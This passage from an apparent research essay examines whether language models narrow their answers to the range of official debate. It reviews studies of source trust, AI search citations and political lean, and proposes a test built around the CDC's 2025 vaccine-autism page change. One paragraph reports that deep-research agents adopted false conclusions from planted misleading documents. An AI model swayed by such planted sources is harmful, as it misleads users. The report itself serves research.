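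Tang and Lin use a simple rule for when changing answers helps. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are right. If it abandons 10% of the right ones, it loses nine, so it has to correct nine of its ten wrong answers to break even. In general, a model with accuracy *a* gains only if it changes its wrong answers more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as often as its right ones. Of all the models they tested, including four newer ones, only Claude Opus 4.8 met this threshold when a specialist disagreed.

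The other assistant in this experiment always contradicted the model, so its disagreement gave no information about the right answer. The model had no access to this fact, but it still had the excerpt, which a careful reader would have reread.

Unexplained disagreement overturned correct answers even when it came from an anonymous assistant rather than a specialist. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10% of its correct answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9% when the assistant was labeled a specialist. The specialist label made Gemini 2.0 Flash's final answers slightly more accurate. When Tang and Lin gave both kinds of assistant the same short argument, the label increased reversals by about 4 to 6 points in three older models and by an average of 2 points in the four newer ones.

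The defence also assumes that the label is true. A 90% track record is good evidence if somebody has measured it, but anyone can write "verified" on a web page. Kumar and Chopra's note didn't identify the source or who had verified it, so it is hard to justify abandoning a well-known fact because of it.

A document's layout, which is even easier to fake, can also sway models. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI agents that search for information and write reports by giving them misleading documents. The agents adopted the false conclusion 61% of the time when the source had high authority and 46% when it had low authority. Format made a bigger difference, with rates of 61% for documents that looked like research papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. News articles, at 44%, were less persuasive than blogs. This fits the earlier finding that models learn more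 readily from formal text, and it gives an advantage to any ministry or think tank that publishes its views as a technical report.

### From birth dates to policy disputes

A civil registry is the best place to look up someone's date of birth. But if the question is whether sanctions are working, the government that imposed them has an interest in the answer, and people may disagree about what the sanctions were for. Models also know something about real sanctions, whereas they knew nothing about Silverbine Heights. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may not hold for every topic and source. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view.

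Their ranking also can't show whether a model would side with officials or experts when they disagree on questions like the origin of COVID-19, because it includes no scientific bodies.

Asking a model to choose between two answers is also a poor test of indexing. A model could favor a ministry's figures over a blogger's and still give a full account of the case against the ministry's policy. Or it could treat both sources as equally reliable and leave out the policy's critics because no official agreed with them.

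### Which sources AI search tools cite

A model's deference to a source can only affect its answer if its search returns that source. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025. GPT-4o mini cited an average of 11 outlets per topic, compared with about 20 for Google News.

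Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than Google News to cite the White House, the State Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and less likely to cite the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. It also favoured the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, which often criticise governments, so it seems to have favoured institutions on both sides of an argument over the press, rather than officials in particular. All three models are now old, and current ones may search differently.

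Other audits give different figures for how much these tools rely on news. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems and found that only 9% were to news sources. Those citations were concentrated among a few outlets and leaned liberal. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), news made up 31% of ChatGPT's citations and 16% of Perplexity's, while "official" sites made up 34% and 44%. That paper studies how organisations can get AI search tools to cite them, so "official" need not mean governmental. The figures probably differ partly because the researchers asked different questions.

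*Answer Bubbles* (2026) audited OpenAI's Search GPT and found that it cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries. It also cited Reuters and the Associated Press, mostly for queries about sports, politics and news. Bennett's indexing hypothesis covers wire services like these, so indexed news can enter a model's answers directly through their reports.

The largest of these audits, *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026), compared news outlets' shares of AI citations with their shares of web traffic. It measured concentration by adding up the squares of the shares, so a doubling is like halving the number of equal competitors. Citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, depending on the AI system. The systems also tended to cite a country's state-controlled media when the question was in that country's language. Retrieval could therefore add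 to the differences between languages that Waight and colleagues attribute to training text.

Smaller studies suggest that the pattern depends on the country and the tool. *Generative artificial intelligence and local media* (Sarrionandia, Peña-Fernández and Pérez-Dasilva, 2025) found that five chatbots favoured national media even when asked about local or regional affairs in the Basque Country. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) studied a system in Iceland that never cited RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster, in 287 answers based on web searches. RÚV is the country's most widely used news source, so neither public funding nor a large audience guarantees that a search tool will cite an outlet.

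### How indexing could reach an answer within hours

Suppose that on Monday, senators are arguing over sanctions. A model with web search retrieves ten recent articles, and five quote senators who oppose the sanctions. On Tuesday, those senators accept a compromise. If reporters index their coverage to the debate among officials, they will write little about the case against sanctions on Wednesday, and a search that favours recent pages might return only one article that mentions it. The model's parameters have not changed, but its answer now contains much less opposition. With search turned off, it would give much the same answer on both days.

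The model could narrow the range further. If eight of the ten articles repeat the same statement from party leaders, repetition and official attribution both give that statement an advantage over the one remaining critic. An answer based on only a few sources could also easily miss a lone critic. Search GPT cited a median of three sources in *Answer Bubbles*, while ChatGPT cited an average of almost 15 in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026).

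Search can also widen the range of arguments a model finds. Monday's articles stay online, as do the critics' own websites, and a model that searches specifically for arguments against the sanctions may find both. Viewers of an evening news programme that has dropped the story won't hear those arguments there. The audits don't show which effect is stronger, because they mostly count the outlets a model cites, not the arguments it takes from them. To find out, researchers would have to ask a model the same question each day through a change in official debate and record what it retrieved.

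## Whose opinions do model answers resemble: officials, experts, journalists or the public?

Comparing a model's answers with each group's recorded opinions is easier than tracking how those answers respond when official debate changes. Researchers have recently compared models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, economists, journalists and voters. On questions about American policy, models' answers mostly resemble those of Democratic voters. Models also agree fairly often with economists, at least when economists agree with each other. There is less evidence that they resemble officials or journalists.

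### Moderate or expert?

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch argues that chatbots move people from extreme positions towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances". His data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American adults, according to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* On average, Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides became less extreme, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

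The users in this analysis were also language models. James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch gave half of them political views based on survey data and had them talk to the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

If a chatbot's responses score −0.2 on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), a user who starts at −0.9 ends at −0.76, and one who starts at +0.9 ends at +0.68. Both become more moderate only because the formula moves every user a fifth of the way towards the chatbot. The analysis is therefore evidence about where chatbots' responses fall on the scale, not about whether they change anyone's mind.

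Rosen-Birch objects that the persuasion study Burn-Murdoch cited for this method tested models instructed to persuade people. Without that instruction, a short conversation may have no effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025; since updated with newer models), 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with a model for three minutes at a time. Models without such an instruction moved people's positions by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Instructing a model to argue for one side raised its effect by 10.6 points.

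There is less evidence that chatbots are "expert-aligned" than that they are "moderate". The Cooperative Election Study (CES) asks members of the public for their opinions, so a score near the middle of its scale can't show agreement with experts, whose view is sometimes at one end. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. Those answers match expert opinion and contradict some prominent American officials, including President Trump. But the prestige press also rejects these claims, so the result can't show whether chatbots' answers are closer to the views of experts or to those of newspapers.

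The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) questions what the scale counts as extreme. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, its author reports that the survey data accentuated differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, almost every position on the scale falls within the range of official debate, and the scale could not show whether a chatbot left out views outside that range.

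### Voters

Aldahoul and colleagues used the same survey and found the models to be further left. They told 41 models to pretend to be American voters and give one-word answers to 46 questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and healthcare. They combined each model's answers into a single score, on a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

All 41 models were on the Democratic side. Some, including GPT-4o, were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more conservative than the average weak Democrat. The Grok models were the most conservative on average, but this test does not support calling them centre-right.

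A model can score to the left of the average strong Democrat without giving any radical answers. Most strong Democrats give some conservative answers, so a model that gave the usual Democratic answer every time would score well to the left of their average. The questions also offered only two options, such as "support" and "oppose", which left no way to express a position outside the debate between the parties.

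When Aldahoul and colleagues scored the issues separately, roughly half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal positions were concentrated on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. If models had absorbed a consensus among elites, one might expect them to be moderate on each issue instead.

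Aldahoul and colleagues describe models as inconsistent in the way that moderate voters are, with strong views that cancel out. Their survey results fit this description poorly. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, and calculated the variance of each model's answers:

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

Variance runs from 0, for a model that always takes the same side, to 1, for a model that splits its answers evenly. Models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side and is almost the same as the average for strong partisans (0.61). The median voter's variance was 0.79, or about 73% of answers on one side.

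The liberal lean doesn't seem to come from the instruction to play a voter, because the models that still took positions without it mostly gave the same answers. Later training may explain more of the lean. In three model families, the pretrained versions were mostly near the centre, while the versions trained to follow instructions were close to strong Democrats.

A model can also predict public opinion without answering as the public would. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 CES questions for 20 groups, such as white conservative women. They asked it either to predict how a group's answers would divide or to answer 20 times as a member of the group. The predictions were closer to the real answers than the role-played responses in 77% of cases, and the role-playing made the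 groups far too uniform. The survey came out before the model's training data ended, so that data may include some of the results. Still, the study suggests that a model can give a narrow range of answers even when it has information about other views.

### Officials

The same models compare differently with officials. Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to vote on 1,221 bills as if they were members of the House, and compared them with 1,327 legislators who had served since 2007. On the main dimension separating the parties, the models spanned nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative on bills, although it was among the most liberal in the voter survey.

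Judging by their median variance, legislators typically vote with their party's majority about 95% of the time. The models' median variance on bills was 0.66, which corresponds to siding with one party about 79% of the time. Their rulings on Supreme Court cases split nearly evenly. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or case seldom reveals which side is the conservative one, so a model could look moderate simply because it can't tell the sides apart.

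Neither test shows whether models stay within the range of official debate. The researchers took the bills from Congress and allowed models only to vote for, vote against or abstain, so no model could propose something Congress had not considered.

European studies compare models with the stated positions of political parties. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that shows voters which parties they agree with. They converted each model's agreement with the five main parliamentary parties into a hypothetical share of seats, and averaged these on a scale from −1 (The Left) to +1 (the far-right AfD). Every model leaned left, by an average of 9% for models with seven or eight billion parameters and 22% for the largest. The Bundestag leaned right on the same scale, so the models did not match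 the balance among elected officials.

The size of the lean is harder to interpret because Exler and colleagues placed parties according to where they sit in the chamber. This puts the Greens at zero, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. The models tested, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, are also old.

In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen tested the models behind several leading chatbots in early 2026. The models' own answers were at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. The researchers also asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters whose views came from real candidates. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never put Venstre first, although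 it had joined the governing coalition in 2022. Neither a left-wing lean nor deference to the government explains this pattern well.

### Economists

Economists are convenient to compare with models because the University of Chicago's Clark Center has polled panels of leading academics since 2011. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 of the panels' propositions, on subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They compared its choice with the economists' most common answer.

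Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the economists' answer 64.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 63.6%. Grok 4.1 came last at 45.2%, well below Grok 4's 59.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the economists' answer 96.6% of the time, but a high score on this looser measure is easier to get. A model that always chose "agree" would be within one step of "strongly agree", "agree" and "uncertain", which together make up 82% of the economists' individual answers.

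The exact matches may understate how often models agree with economists. Models almost never chose "strongly agree", while economists chose it 13.1% of the time. When "strongly agree" is the economists' most common answer, a model that avoids it cannot match them, even if it takes the same side.

Models did worse when economists were divided. Match rates fell after 2019, but about 74% of the downward trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul controlled for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty. Part of this effect is unavoidable, since the most common answer represents economists poorly when only 40% of them choose it. The models also reported more confidence than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 versus 5.8, so a user could mistake one side of a professional dispute for a consensus.

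The panels publish their results, so a model's training data may include them. In tests of two models that are now old, Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors increased for propositions from just after its training data ended, which suggests that it was partly relying on memory. Claude 3 Haiku's errors did not change significantly.

Gürdal and Torul also compared the models with individual economists. Thirteen of the 15 models agreed slightly more with Nobel laureates than with other economists, and 13 agreed more with market-oriented economists than with those who favour intervention. A general left-wing lean would not easily explain the second result. However, the researchers used only one prompt, which told the models to be economists. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, similarly found that models given forecasters' profiles and economic data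 make predictions like those of real forecasters. Both studies show that models can imitate experts on request, but an ordinary user who doesn't ask for this may not get the experts' view.

### Journalists

Resemblance to journalists is especially relevant because indexing is a journalistic habit. *Going with the Mainstream* (Kang, Vos and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's answers to questions from the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international survey, with those of journalists in the United States, Britain and Germany. The model's answers were closest to those of politically centrist, full-time journalists whose employers had a background in television. They were less like those of journalists who leaned right, worked part-time or had no degree. Among the three countries, the answers most resembled those of journalists in Germany.

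The survey questions covered journalism's role in society, how reporters can know what is true and which reporting methods are ethical. A model's answers could match a television reporter's on these questions and differ from the same reporter's on immigration. The study also compared groups of journalists with each other, so it can't show that GPT-4o's answers resemble those of journalists more than those of professors or civil servants.

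The result is still somewhat relevant to indexing. Kang and colleagues cite research finding that American journalists who embrace the traditional role of monitoring the powerful tend to rely on elite sources and defer to certain institutions. If GPT-4o has learned that idea of good journalism, it might choose sources the same way when it summarises the news. But it could endorse a norm in a survey without following it, and Kang and colleagues do not claim that the resemblance extends to journalistic work.

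### Questionnaires and conversations

Few people ask a chatbot to choose between "support" and "oppose", and models may answer ordinary questions differently. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised a widely shared paper that had found a liberal bias in ChatGPT. Willison (2023) recounts in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that the paper had tested an older model and made it choose among four levels of agreement. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked open-ended questions, the models were far more likely to answer neutrally.

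Forced choices can also produce answers unrelated to politics. In a test by Aldahoul and colleagues, the pretrained version of Mistral Nemo chose "support" for every policy when that option came first and "oppose" for every policy when the order was reversed. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites research in which models' political answers could become statistically random after researchers corrected for the position of the options. Aldahoul and colleagues' main results are less vulnerable to this problem because nearly all their models gave much the same answers when the options were shuffled.

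Aldahoul and colleagues also took 883 political questions from real ChatGPT conversations and put them to five other models. A panel of three models judged whether each response was liberal, conservative or neutral. Between 64% and 80% of responses were neutral, depending on the model. Every model gave more liberal responses than conservative ones, and the gap was 7% of all responses for Grok 4.1 Fast and 23.5% for Mistral Large 3. So the questionnaires were right about the direction of the models' lean but made them seem much more partisan than they usually are in conversation. The judges often disagreed with each other, and two of them were made by companies whose models they were judging. Neither a neutral rating nor a good score on the developers' tests of even-handedness rules out indexing.

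Model answers also vary with the kind of request. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on 50 policy questions and found that all of them would argue for either side when asked to. When a user wanted advice on a real decision, the models followed the user's stated preference less closely, and the models' own positions had more influence. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, though a small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral.

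### When the groups agree with each other

Even a perfect measure of resemblance would leave a problem, because the groups overlap. Suppose most economists expect a new tariff to raise prices, and a model says that it will. What this reveals about the model depends on what officials and educated liberals think:

| | Officials expect higher prices | Officials deny that prices will rise |
|---|---|---|
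| Educated liberals expect higher prices | The answer matches all three groups | The answer matches economists and liberals, but not officials |
| Educated liberals deny that prices will rise | The answer matches economists and officials, but not liberals | The answer matches economists alone |

Only the bottom-right case separates economists from both of the other groups. In the top-left case, the model could have learned its answer from any of the three groups, or from the evidence that persuaded them all. Most of the studies don't identify which case their questions belong to. When a model gives a liberal answer about climate policy, for example, the CES shows that Democratic voters agree with it, but not whether climate scientists or members of Congress do.

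The resemblance to Democratic voters has the best support, because it appears in many models, under several wordings and, more weakly, in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closest to liberals and graduates. But models that answer like Democrats when they play voters can answer like market-oriented economists when they play economists, so they may be following the role the prompt suggests more than any one group.

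None of these comparisons tests for indexing, because each was made at a single date. A model whose answers match the views of Congress today might give the same answers after those views changed. A model whose answers differ from most officials' views could still give critics less space whenever officials stop arguing.

A preference for the status quo could also be mistaken for indexing. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% when the same trade-off was presented as new. If a chatbot began to support a law after Congress passed it, it might do so because the policy was now in force rather than because the law's opponents in Congress had gone quiet.

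Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* offers a little evidence about change over time. It reports no significant change in most chatbots' political quiz results as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the exception. This counts against the idea that models simply adopt the views of whoever is in power. It is weaker evidence against indexing, because a new administration can change which side is winning without changing the range of views among officials. The quizzes measured slant, and Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer them.

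## How could one test a model for indexing?

No published study appears to have run Bennett's test on a language model. Researchers have compared models' answers with the opinions of various groups at a single date, and a few teams ask models the same questions every day or week. A test for indexing would combine the two approaches by tracking official debate and a model's answers over the same period, then checking whether the answers change when officials change their positions but the evidence, expert opinion and public opinion stay the same.

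### Measuring the debate

Researchers would need issues on which official debate collapsed, as it did over contra aid in 1986, issues on which it widened, and, for comparison, issues on which officials' positions hardly changed. Choosing all of these from the records of Congress is safer than choosing them from the news, because a list based on coverage would miss issues on which officials agreed at once and reporters lost interest. A model may have learned only one side of those issues.

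Votes show how many legislators took each side, but only on proposals that reached the floor, and usually with just two options. Speeches contain more positions, and counting each speaker once would prevent a senator who speaks often from being counted as several people. The White House and the agencies don't vote, so researchers would have to add their statements and decide how much weight to give them. No weighting is obviously right, so they should report results under more than one.

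For governments that publish little real debate, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* offers a large collection of state media articles that show the official line. The articles are less useful for measuring disagreement among officials, because state media have good reason to leave it out.

Data on expert and public opinion should come from surveys taken at about the same time. The Clark Center's panels survey economists, but in many other fields researchers would probably have to run their own survey.

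Researchers should leave prestige press coverage out of the main calculation. If coverage carries officials' views into a model, controlling for it would remove part of the effect the test is meant to find. Researchers could add coverage in a second calculation to see how much of the effect passes through it.

### Asking the questions and coding the answers

The questions should be open, such as "Should the United States keep its sanctions on this country?", and worded the same way throughout. They shouldn't name officials, because a name would cue the model about whose debate to describe. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a short primer on monitoring models, argues that prompts need to mirror real use to produce meaningful results, so some of the questions should come from actual conversations.

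A model can answer the same question differently each time. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Even that is too few for one question. Suppose a model presents the critics' case in half of its answers. With 20 answers, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. For a change between two dates it is about 16 points, so a real fall of 25 points could easily look like chance. Ten questions per issue with 20 answers each would reduce the error to about 5 points, or somewhat more, since answers to similar questions tend to move together.

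Repeating questions more often can't make up for having too few issues. Even a thousand answers about one set of sanctions reveal little about whether the model indexes in general. Thirty issues would be close to the 35 crises that Zaller and Chiu studied. Asking ten questions per issue, 20 times each, would produce 6,000 answers per model at each date.

Before collecting answers, researchers should list the possible positions on each issue, including some that no official holds. Historians, foreign governments and campaign groups are good sources for positions that Congress ignored. Coders would then record whether an answer states each position as fact, presents it as legitimate, dismisses it or leaves it out. These categories roughly follow Hallin's spheres. They matter because an answer can mention a view only to reject it, and a search for the view would count that as inclusion.

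Coders could turn the codes into shares by counting the arguments an answer gives for each position it treats as legitimate. An answer with six arguments for keeping sanctions and two for lifting them would score 75/25.

### The regression and a worked example

A regression can then estimate how closely a model's shares follow each group's. For a given position on issue *i* at date *t*:

M(i,t) = a(i) + d(t) + b₁O(i,t) + b₂E(i,t) + b₃P(i,t) + error

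M is the position's share in the model's answers, and O, E and P are its shares among officials, experts and the public. The term a(i) accounts for whatever stays constant about an issue, such as a model's general tendency to argue against sanctions. The term d(t) accounts for changes that affect all issues at once, such as a new version that gives more balanced answers. The coefficient b₁ measures indexing. With expert and public opinion held constant, a 10-point shift among officials goes with a 10-point shift in the model's answers if b₁ is 1, and with no shift if b₁ is 0.

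The shares describe slant. For range, the researchers could use the effective number of views, which is the exponential of the entropy:

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each position's share, and the sum covers all the positions. Two equal positions give an N of 2, and three equal positions give an N of 3. A position with a tiny share adds very little to N.

Suppose officials split 70/30 in favour of keeping sanctions, and most of the opponents then give up, leaving a 95/5 split. Expert and public opinion do not change.

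| | Shares before | Shares after | Effective number of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 70/30 | 95/5 | 1.84 → 1.22 |
| Experts | 50/50 | 50/50 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Public | 45/55 | 45/55 | 1.99 → 1.99 |
| Fully indexed model | 70/30 | 95/5 | 1.84 → 1.22 |
| Partly indexed model | 60/40 | 70/30 | 1.96 → 1.84 |
| Unindexed model | 50/50 | 50/50 | 2.00 → 2.00 |

The partly indexed model moves 10 points while officials move 25, which gives an estimated b₁ of 0.4. If its answers on the comparison issues also drifted 3 points in the same direction, only 7 of the 10 points would need explaining, and the estimate would fall to 0.28.

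This example tests only the proportional reading of indexing. On the parametric reading, a model could stay at 60/40 because some officials still oppose the sanctions. It would drop the critics' case only when the last influential opponent gave up. To test that, researchers would check whether any influential official still holds a position, and whether the model's answer treats that position as legitimate at all. They would have to decide beforehand whether 5% of Congress counts as influential. Bennett's theory excludes a lone extremist, but five senators could decide a vote in a closely divided Senate.

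Researchers also have to calculate the effective number for each answer before averaging. If half of a model's answers give only the case for sanctions and half give only the case against, the pooled answers have an effective number of 2, but every user sees just one view.

### Existing measures of range

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed "Overton pluralism" as a goal for language models, meaning that an answer should cover the whole range of reasonable responses to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that are politically acceptable at a given time. Researchers can measure Overton pluralism by counting how many of the reasonable positions appear in an answer, or by asking people with different opinions whether the answer represents their views.

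Counting positions is simpler than calculating an effective number, but it is less sensitive. An answer with 95% of its arguments on one side and 5% on the other gets the full count of two positions, although its effective number is only 1.22.

The result also depends on who decides which positions are reasonable. If the list of positions comes from current official debate, an indexed model will always score well, because the list and the model's answers will both narrow when that debate does. Asking the public avoids this problem when many people hold a view that no official defends. But a high score for Overton pluralism at a single date can't rule out indexing.

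### Getting variation over time

The most obvious test is to compare successive versions of a model whose training text ends at different dates. Researchers can do this with old models that are still available, but the versions also differ in many other ways. *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, by Washington and Yilma, describes a small test of this kind. Yilma asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot about the same 11 false health claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. ChatGPT at first treated the use of ivermectin against COVID-19 as a matter of some debate, and later called claims false more readily.

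It also began to name specific public health institutions on more topics, while Gemini stopped naming them and offered general links instead. If both chatbots had only been following official debate, they should have changed in the same way, so at least one of them probably changed because of something its developer did. Yilma cautions that the test reflects one user's experience, but it still shows that comparing two dates can be misleading without comparison issues and models from several companies.

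Researchers could avoid many of these problems by training their own models on dated text. They might train one copy on text from before a vote and an otherwise identical copy on text that continues for a year after it. Finance researchers already train models with strict cutoff dates, so that a model predicting an old share price can't have been trained on text about what happened next. Such models are usually small and may not write good political answers. Dates on web pages are also unreliable, since a page from 2019 may contain a paragraph added in 2025. A later cutoff also brings in everything else from that year, including new evidence, so it would be more informative to keep the cutoff the same and remove only the officials' statements from one copy's text.

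Turning web search on and off would help separate the effects of retrieval from those of training. Suppose that after officials agree, the share of answers presenting the critics' case falls from 60% to 35% with search on, but only from 60% to 55% with search off. Retrieval then accounts for about 20 of the 25 points. If the model version is the same, the other 5 must come from chance or from an unannounced change by the developer.

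Researchers could also edit what the model retrieves. They could write two versions of ten articles about an invented dispute, varying only how many senators oppose the policy. The evidence, the polls and an economist's argument against the policy would be identical in both. If the model gives the economist less space when fewer senators oppose the policy, it is adding its own indexing to any it inherits from the selection of news. This would be the cleanest test, because the researchers control everything the model reads about the dispute. However, a model may treat an invented dispute differently from one covered in thousands of its training documents.

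One could also ask a model the same question in several languages, since Waight and colleagues found that models' answers can reflect the media of the country where people speak the language. If American officials come to agree on an issue and Danish officials don't, an indexed model might narrow the range of views in its English answers but not in its Danish ones. A similar change in both languages would be hard to interpret, because American text also influences answers in other languages.

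### When officials part from experts

The most telling natural experiments happen when officials change their position and experts do not. A good example began on 19 November 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism. The old page said research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to HealthDay (2025). The new one called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. That wording was still there in July 2026, when the blogger Mary Pezzulo quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*.

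The change is useful for this test because the evidence didn't prompt it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the new page cited no new research. A former senior CDC official told the paper that none of the several CDC scientists she had spoken to knew about the change. Other governments also provide a comparison. An expert interviewed by ABC 17 News said that Canada, Mexico, Britain and other European countries stood by the original statement.

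American officials were divided. The health department defended the new text, while Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, objected, and other health agency pages still had their old wording the next day, CBS News reported. The changed page kept its old header, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the footnote, which attributes keeping the header to an agreement with the committee's chair.

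This division lets researchers distinguish indexing from source deference. A model that deferred to the CDC would adopt its new position that a link remains possible. A model that indexed would present the question as a dispute, because officials were now openly disagreeing. A model that followed the experts would still answer that vaccines do not cause autism, and might add that the CDC had changed its page and scientists objected. Coders would have to separate the last two answers carefully, since both could mention the disagreement but only the indexing answer would treat it as a reason for doubt.

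There appears to be no study comparing chatbots' answers before and after this change, but there are a few records from each period. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* reports that GPT-4, asked before the change whether vaccines were linked to autism, answered that no credible scientific evidence supported the claim. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, October 2026) describes an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, in which ChatGPT still answered that the best available evidence showed the measles vaccine did not cause autism. In the same set of answers, it cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses, so it still used the agency as an authority on the schedule but did not repeat its new position on autism.

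These answers suggest that ChatGPT followed the experts, but the evidence is weak because they come from different models and differently worded questions. The measles question is also easier than the one the CDC raised, which concerned infant vaccines in general. Researchers have not tested every vaccine individually for a link with autism, although the existing evidence consistently points against a link. A model that started to mention this gap would be giving a more precise answer, and the change wouldn't necessarily mean it was following officials.

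A February 2025 audit of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok might provide a better baseline. Two experts rated the chatbots' answers to questions about vaccines and other health topics that attract misinformation, and judged almost half of the answers problematic (HealthDay, 2026). Repeating the questions now would show whether the answers about vaccines had changed more than those about cancer or nutrition, topics with no change comparable to the one the CDC made to its page.

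The test should also track public opinion. In April 2025, 63% of American adults had already heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and many were unsure about it, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025). If the new CDC page makes more people doubtful, a model could later follow the public and appear to be following officials. The months just after the change are therefore more informative than later years.

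The official position has also kept changing. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccinations in August 2026, although research led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had not yet produced evidence of a link with autism. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer felt able to send families to the CDC for information, and that some were writing their own. Researchers could also test whether models' answers shift around each of these dates.

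KFF reported a CDC panel's decision to end the universal recommendation of hepatitis B vaccination. This decision is a possible second case, but it needs different questions. The test would have to ask whether newborns should have the vaccine and why, because the correct answer to "What does the CDC recommend?" changes with the policy.

Indexing is probably hard to detect with questions about vaccines, because the research is extensive and developers have strong reasons to train models against medical misinformation. A model that keeps its answer when officials reopen a settled question may still leave out critics of a war once both parties support it. The test therefore also needs cases like El Salvador, in which officials come to agree while experts remain divided.

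### A chatbot that should fail the test

A good test should also detect indexing where it is strongly expected. America.gov, the US government chatbot that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026, is a useful check because it is advertised as answering only from official government sources.

When the president's claims conflicted with federal records, the US government's chatbot, America.gov, often used the records. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the first day it answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) describes its response to Trump's statement that the country was "requiring" 72 childhood injections. The chatbot answered that there was no such requirement and that the CDC provides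 guidance for clinicians. A researcher who measured official opinion by the president's speeches would have concluded that America.gov didn't follow officials, when it was following other officials' data.

Health questions are a more direct test, because the chatbot's answers to them cite agencies that Kennedy runs. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions, including some about autism and vaccines, and found both correct and incorrect answers. If the proposed test can't find a difference between America.gov and an ordinary chatbot on questions where the agencies have departed from expert opinion, it probably isn't sensitive enough to find indexing elsewhere.

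### What could go wrong

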